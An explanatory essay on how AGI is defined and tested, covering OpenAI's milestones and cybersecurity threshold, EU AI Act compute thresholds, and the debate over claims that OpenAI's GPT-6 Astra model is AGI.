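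Both milestones specify the length and kind of task and how much direction the system may need. They are much narrower than the charter's definition, and OpenAI can test them on its own projects. But the word "intern" doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed, and OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the company's two- to four-hour research tasks. The claim to have reached the milestone therefore depends heavily on which longer tasks count as well defined, and OpenAI itself chose the milestone, supplied the tasks and announced the result.

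The step from intern to researcher also involves more than handling longer tasks. A system could complete week-long tasks that someone else specified and still be unable to decide which questions are worth a week of work. OpenAI would need a separate test for that ability.

### The EU's general-purpose models

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models" without mentioning human-level intelligence. It defines them as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many products.

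Because "significant generality" is vague, the European Commission added a rule of thumb in 2025. A model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model trained with as much computation that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, because it is not general enough.

The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also apply the label to models below the threshold. The underlying standard is whether a model matches the most advanced AI models, rather than people.

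A common estimate of training computation is 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) × the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The model would count as general-purpose but fall below the threshold for systemic risk. If the developer doubled the training data, the total would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the stricter duties would apply.

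A developer can calculate how much computation training will use before it starts, but can test the model's abilities only afterward. However, Sarma and colleagues call computation thresholds crude, because the same amount of computation can produce very different abilities, developers can aim just below the threshold, and outsiders often can't verify the figures. They recommend using computation only as a supplement to other measures.

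Laws and companies' own frameworks are starting to overlap. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its safety practices fit the EU's code of practice and California's law on advanced AI. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

### What narrower thresholds gain and lose

Narrow thresholds are useful mainly because people can decide in advance what to do when a model reaches one. For example, a claim that a model can attack well-defended computer systems gives its developer a reason to restrict access and improve containment, while calling the same model AGI suggests no particular precaution.

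OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold has already influenced its decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out its unreleased model Astra having reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that this evidence and the Hugging Face attack had made stronger safeguards during training more urgent. OpenAI had paused part of that training for two weeks. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, days before people began arguing publicly about whether the model was AGI.

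The same case shows that narrower wording doesn't end disputes. After the July attack, experts disagreed about whether OpenAI's existing models had already crossed the Critical threshold. One expert told Fortune that the threshold might require a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. Wildeford thought that if the attack didn't qualify, OpenAI needed to explain much better how its threshold worked. Further tests can resolve much of this disagreement because it is about which flaws the model could exploit, but they can't decide whether AGI requires lasting memory.

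Each of the narrower thresholds covers a danger that somebody has already thought of, so a model below all of them could still cause a new kind of harm. A measure of general ability might give some warning, because a system improving at almost everything is probably also improving at things nobody has listed. The EU's use of generality and computation partly fills this gap.

Separate thresholds for each ability can also miss dangerous combinations. A model might fall just below the thresholds for cybersecurity, persuasion and independent planning, yet be dangerous because it can use all three together. Testers could add a threshold for that combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of abilities. Ten abilities form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

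The companies' thresholds also leave the public's broader questions unanswered. A worker who wants to know whether machines will soon do most jobs learns little from a test of hacking or AI research. Measures of automation across many occupations are more useful for that, whether or not anyone calls the result AGI.

A narrow threshold can be precise and still be controlled by the company it applies to. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some changes made the wording clearer, and a company should revise its rules as it learns more. But the company that writes the threshold also runs most of the tests, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and can change it before the next model arrives. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models would address this problem better than a more exact definition.

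## Claims that AGI has already arrived

Public claims that an existing system is AGI go back at least to 2023. People who make these claims and people who reject them often agree about what the system can do. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, using a threshold it had written in advance. Two days later, the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" without applying a written threshold, and left them to decide whether Astra was AGI.

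### Claims before Astra

In March 2023 Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, about an early version of GPT-4. They gave the model problems that were unlikely to be in its training data, such as how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 experts, which describes it as a general ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, understand complex ideas and learn quickly and from experience.

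"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" concluded that one could reasonably see GPT-4 as an early but incomplete AGI. "Incomplete" matters because GPT-4 didn't learn from experience after its training and so failed part of the paper's definition of intelligence. That definition also doesn't specify a passing score or which people to compare a system with. As Aguilera Briones observes, people largely agreed about what GPT-4 had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

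Agüera y Arcas and Norvig dropped the qualification that October. They compared the language models of the time with ENIAC, a 1945 machine that many people regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although its successors soon far surpassed it. The comparison is a good answer to the view that the first AGI has to be impressive at everything. But a computer is general-purpose if people can program it to do any calculation, given enough time and memory, and nobody has an equally exact test for a language model. The essay treats models as general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do, but it doesn't specify how much of this ability is enough.

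In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence at the human level. By general intelligence they meant enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability. They objected that critics often demand perfection or superhuman range, which no person has. That objection is fair to raise against Hassabis's relativity test, which almost everyone would fail, but it is less convincing when the missing ability is lasting memory, which nearly everyone has. Other definitions use percentiles to try to specify how much depth is enough.

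### What Brockman and Huang claimed

At the GPT-6 Astra briefing, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He expected people looking back in a couple of years to conclude that AGI was created around this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Axios quoted in the headline of *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

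He was more direct when someone asked whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Tech Trenches quotes his answer in English as "For me personally, I do think we're there." The Israeli news site ynet covered the exchange in *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*.

This was a personal judgement, not a formal finding by the company. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a passage from The New Stack in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model as the most intelligent and best aligned in the world. It does not declare Astra to be AGI, as Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills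 improve* point out.

Some reports made Brockman's claim sound firmer than it was. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) said he had told reporters that the model qualifies as AGI. In the remarks it quotes, he says he thinks "we're there" but leaves it "up to the reader to decide for themselves" whether Astra qualifies. The AGI Society attributes the "we're there" remark to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, but the remark isn't in that interview.

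Brockman told Stratechery that he expected one model to cross most people's threshold for AGI, but he was unsure which: "Maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model." He had once imagined a moment that everyone would recognise, but it "hasn't played out like that at all".

Brockman came closest to a definition earlier in 2026. He put himself at "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, whose headline attributes his personal estimate to the company. He thought AGI would still have uneven abilities but could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. This standard is demanding because it depends on how the system does in its weakest areas. On the tests in OpenAI's launch materials, Astra scored 72.6% at operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0), 59.3% at professional tasks (Agents'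 Last Exam) and 41.4% at automating workflows with many steps (AutomationBench). Those scores are hard to reconcile with "almost any" task, but people would make mistakes on these tests too, so a fair verdict would need human scores.

On 7 September Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived" with Astra's release. He did not define AGI or claim that Astra had met the test he accepted in March, which was for an AI to build a company worth a billion dollars, even if only briefly. Huang also has a commercial interest in the claim, because OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors and Brockman describes Nvidia as OpenAI's preferred supplier of computing power.

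In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026), Bauschard, who writes about education, treats Brockman's statement as a claim about the start of a historical era. The smartphone era began before phones had most of their present features, and the AGI era could likewise begin with an imperfect model. Brockman probably meant this, but this reading makes the statement almost impossible to test in 2026, because only later events can show when an era began. Bauschard's own verdict is "proto-AGI".

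### Supporters and critics

The consultancy Forrester supports the claim using a definition it published before Astra. It expected AGI to develop in four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. It forecast that the first stage would arrive between 2026 and 2030. A competent AGI works effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision" and carries out related tasks over several days. It recognises gaps in its knowledge but does not reliably fill them, and it uses context and self-criticism to improve its work.

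Forrester deserves credit for writing this down first, but the threshold is very low. A system that works in one domain under close supervision lacks the generality that AGI's name implies and the autonomy that OpenAI's charter requires. The label is also confusing, because Google DeepMind's scale uses "Competent AGI" for a much higher level.

More than a fifth of the researchers in the October 2026 Cybernews poll also thought that AGI, as the poll defined it, already existed.

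Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He said he would eat his hat if testers didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Testing this prediction would be easy, and would resemble Legg's proposed search for ordinary tasks that a system fails. Finding such tasks would count heavily against Astra under Legg's definition of minimal AGI, but much less under any definition that requires only "most" tasks.

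Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to both of OpenAI's definitions of AGI. She thinks the charter's wording favours productivity over care, responsibility and ethical judgement. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans, at what, and with which tools. She does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to support the judgement. That is a good reason to reject Brockman's claim as unproven, but it is an equally good reason to doubt anyone who is certain that Astra isn't AGI.

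Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has used Astra. He told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is a surprising argument against calling Astra AGI, because a system that could do everything Goertzel can do, but faster, would far outperform most people. However, he can only have been speaking about the work he gave it, and a few weeks of one expert's work is a small sample.

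Brockman's invitation to let readers decide also relies on impressions that may be mistaken. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argues that the models benefit from the "Eliza effect", people's tendency to credit a program with human abilities it lacks. R&D World quotes him calling the models "deeply flawed imitators" in an October 2025 talk. Astra did not exist then, and "imitators" seems a poor description of a model that learns unfamiliar games faster than people do. But if the effect is real, a user's impression is weak evidence about AGI, and Jones and Bergen's results show how easily a persona can change such impressions.

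Goldstuck suggested that OpenAI should have had Astra conduct the launch briefing itself and take reporters' questions. That would have been good publicity but poor evidence of AGI, because a model that can answer questions fluently for an hour might still be unable to finish a week's work.

Siegler thinks that Brockman used AGI as a marketing term and that the claim distracts from real progress. He finds it more interesting that earlier models played a significant part in supervising Astra's training. He thinks AI taking over more of this work and speeding it up would matter far more than a declaration of AGI. This is close to the argument for separate thresholds for automated research.

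### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, an organisation for researchers in the field, noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. On 10 September it therefore assessed Astra against tests researchers have proposed over the decades, while stating that no generally accepted test exists.

The list begins with Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain from how they built it. The AGI Society could offer only evidence from earlier GPT models for both tests. This evidence is weaker than a result for Astra, because a later model won't necessarily pass under other conditions just because an earlier one passed.

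Other proposals include the coffee test, the robot student test and Nilsson's employment test. In the Piaget-MacGyver Room, a machine has to improvise solutions to new problems with the objects it finds. The comparison also covers robotics, self-driving and the automation of scientific discovery. The AGI Society found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of these dimensions. There seems to be no published run of the coffee test or the robot student test with Astra, and both would need a robot as well as a model. Someone who limits AGI to cognitive work can disregard the coffee test but has less reason to disregard the robot student test, because most of a degree is reading, writing and learning over several years.

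The available results are mostly scores on fixed sets of tasks with clear answers. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, but even with tools it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. Neither benchmark tests whether a system can remember a colleague's advice or manage a project for a month.

The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of several models. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, which outsiders still had to check. Astra had only helped put it into a form that a computer can verify. The proof is therefore little evidence that *Astra* is AGI. It would be better evidence for the broader claim that at least one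 of OpenAI's models is AGI. According to ynet, the question Brockman answered was about the company.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Marcus answered Huang by pointing to a test of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had written for a bet about what AI could do by the end of 2027. According to the AGI Society, a system that could do at least eight of them would provide strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

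One task is to watch a new film, follow the plot and describe it without inventing anything, and another is to read a novel and do the same. Others are to write accurate biographies, write legal briefs without made-up cases, master a new video game within hours, write more than 10,000 lines of reliable code from a plain-language description, and turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The remaining three are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help.

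Because a system must do eight tasks to pass, it needs at least one of the three prize-level tasks even if it does all seven of the others. Hardly anyone could pass, since few people can do even one of those three and most lawyers can't write software. The threshold is therefore well above the abilities of an ordinary adult, although a system would not need to match the best people at everything.

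There is plausible evidence that Astra can do two of the ten tasks. It learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 quickly, although commercial video games are longer and messier. It also reportedly helped to formalise the Navier–Stokes proof, but one proof doesn't show that it can formalise any proof in the literature. Nobody seems to have published a verdict on all ten tasks. Several also need human judges, who could disagree about, for example, whether a novel deserved a prize.

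Unlike Brockman's statement, the test prevents either side from later choosing whichever tasks suit it, because Marcus and Brundage fixed the tasks, the number required and the deadline before the systems existed.

### Aguilera Briones's comparison of definitions

Aguilera Briones examined which kinds of definition would support the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim is a composite of those made in 2023–2025, and no single person made it in those words.

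The preprint first rates each kind of definition as low, partial or high on five questions:

- Can competent people turn the definition into a test and agree on the outcome?
- Does it require breadth across very different fields?
- Does it state whether the system must act autonomously?
- Does it specify the people or the standard for comparison?
- Does the rule keep the same meaning over time?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from a verdict, who certifies it and who can change it. Aguilera Briones doesn't combine the answers into a total, because that would hide the reasons for disagreement.

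Definitions based on cognitive tests and on learning new skills did best, with three high ratings and two partial ones. The definition in OpenAI's charter got five partial ratings. The loosest kind, which requires a system to beat people on some chosen set of tasks, got one partial rating and four low ones, and was the only kind that could confirm the claim. The person making the claim can choose the tasks, and the words "well-educated adult" make the standard sound broader than it is. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same comparison but require a full range of abilities.

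This explains how an arrival claim can seem convincing without meeting a demanding definition. The ratings deserve less confidence because Aguilera Briones alone chose, grouped and scored the definitions and wrote the claim under examination. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that independent raters still have to repeat the work. The evidence also predates Astra.

### Astra under each kind of definition

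The table sets those verdicts beside the evidence on Astra. The verdicts on Astra are judgements from published results, not official classifications.

| Kind of definition | Threshold | Verdict on systems of 2024–2025, Aguilera Briones | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen tasks | Outperform a well-educated adult at many tasks | Met, if the tasks are broad enough | Met |
| Work | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Undecided | Untested as a whole, probably not met |
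| Cognitive abilities | 100% on the ten abilities of the 2025 definition | Not met | Not met by the model alone |
| Learning | Acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently | Not met | Met on the ARC-AGI-3 games, otherwise untested |
| Percentile levels | Competent AGI on Google DeepMind's scale | Not met | Untested |

Astra has improved a great deal at the kind of work the charter describes. On OSWorld 2.0, it scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with Sol's 75. On AutomationBench, it more than doubled Sol's score, which Goldstuck gives as 18.1% and Tech Trenches as 13.3%. According to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, OpenAI also claims that Astra did a job search in under three minutes that would take a person five hours.

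But these tests don't show how often Astra's work is better than a professional's, and OpenAI published no GDPval score for it. On the Remote Labor Index, whose projects aren't a fair sample of the economy, Astra matched or beat professionals on only about a fifth of projects, which is far from "most".

**Cognitive abilities.** Nobody seems to have scored Astra on the full list of abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues use, but a shortfall in any one of them would put it below their 100% threshold. According to Forrester, Astra loses what it has learned when a run ends. If it got no points for storing memories and full marks for everything else, it would score 90%.

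Brockman would probably object to testing the model alone. He told Stratechery that the important question is whether the system can learn from its user and adapt, and that it is a detail whether memory sits inside the model or in written notes. He finds it remarkable how much models have achieved by writing things down. Astra might therefore do better on memory with a good system of notes, but no published test shows how much it would retain over weeks of work. Google DeepMind's ten-faculty profile is also untested.

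**Learning.** Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said Astra had in effect reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3. His statement applies to the run in which Astra kept its private reasoning between moves. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should also be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

But ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a human can acquire. Walsh told Information Age that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are only part of human intelligence. Skills that take people months to learn are still the most important gap.

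**Percentile levels.** Astra clearly reaches Emerging AGI, since ChatGPT did in 2023. To reach Competent AGI, it would have to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. It very probably does so in mathematics and coding, and probably doesn't in video editing or product design. Whether it does so on most tasks can't yet be answered confidently, because the answer depends on which tasks are counted and nobody has built the broad benchmark that Morris and colleagues called for.

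### Whether sceptics move the goalposts

People who claim AGI has arrived often accuse critics of changing the requirements whenever a machine meets them. The accusation is partly true. Musser describes how the field repeatedly changed its criteria to keep machines separate from people after programs learned to win at chess and Go and to hold conversations. Someone who accepted Turing's test in 1950 but rejected it in 2026 would need to explain why.

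The usual reply is that the old tests were poor proxies for general intelligence. Chess seemed to require general intelligence because the people who played it well had it, but Deep Blue won at chess and could do nothing else. Calling it AGI merely to be consistent with the old test would have been silly.

IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* compares such mistakes with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unspoken cues. Tests can also underrate a capable test-taker who doesn't know the procedure or has trouble perceiving the questions. Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 may be partly a mistake of this kind, since the harness discarded its reasoning.

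Simple arithmetic shows what the reply requires. Suppose someone gives a new system a 10% chance of being generally intelligent. They believe that a general system would pass a certain test 95% of the time and a narrow system only 5% of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is general should rise to

0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05), or about 68%.

If narrow systems pass half the time, the second term in the denominator becomes 0.90 × 0.50, and the chance rises only to about 17%. A sceptic who calls the test a poor proxy is arguing for the second calculation. That argument is legitimate if there is separate evidence that narrow systems can pass, but circular if the only evidence is that a machine passed and the sceptic is sure that machines aren't intelligent.

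Deep Blue was easy to rule out as a general intelligence because it could only play chess. Astra is harder to rule out because it does well at mathematics, programming, unfamiliar games and a good deal of office work, so critics have to point to particular failures. The best candidates are its weakness in lasting memory and the four in five freelance projects on which it fell short of a professional. These are much stronger objections than a missing "creative spark", because nobody has defined that term.

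People can also change their view of intelligence for reasons unrelated to winning an argument about AI. Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, told IEEE Spectrum that knowing many facts was a mark of intelligence before encyclopedias and the internet. Now people value the ability to handle new problems more highly. Machines that make a skill widely available may similarly lead people to value it less.

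Aguilera Briones offers a useful way to tell refinement from evasion. A revision is sounder if its authors justify it publicly, label it as a new version, and apply it to future systems rather than to results they already know. ARC Prize did this when it replaced ARC-AGI-1 with ARC-AGI-2, although scores on the two versions aren't comparable. It also said before Astra's result that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI.

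According to Bauschard, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop sees invention as the main remaining gap and plans to make it the focus of ARC-AGI-4. Most people never invent a scientific concept or start a research programme, so if the new benchmark requires that, it will test for more than ordinary human ability. ARC Prize defines AGI by the skills people can acquire, and a test of everyday invention, such as making up a game that other people enjoy, would fit that definition better.

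### Whether companies lower the bar

Critics make the opposite charge against AI companies. Tech Trenches contrasts three standards linked to OpenAI: the charter's test of economic work, the reported $100 billion profit condition in its contract with Microsoft, and Brockman's personal judgement. The last two are each easier to satisfy than the charter's test in some respect, and a personal judgement can't fail. The charter's definition is still on OpenAI's website, but the company launched Astra without trying to show that the model met it.

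The standards did not become steadily easier to meet, because the profit condition was probably added to the charter's test and would have made AGI harder to declare. The change in Altman's own definitions is better evidence that the threshold has fallen. Forrester's definition requires even less, and Forrester doesn't build models, so companies that build models aren't the only ones setting low thresholds.

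Tech Trenches also notes that Brockman spoke 129 days after OpenAI and Microsoft stopped tying OpenAI's payments to technological progress, but it doesn't claim to know his motive. Under the old terms, a verified declaration of AGI could have ended those payments, so OpenAI had more to gain financially from the claim before the change than after it. The new terms made a casual claim safer, because nobody had to convene a panel or go to court over it. This explains why Brockman felt free to use the term, but it is weak evidence that he did so for money.

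OpenAI had a more current commercial reason to make the claim, since it was preparing to go public. But if this was a planned message to investors, the company handled it badly. According to Formosa Deportiva, Altman told the *Sources* podcast a few days before the launch that AGI was "at best" a very poorly defined term and that he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term".
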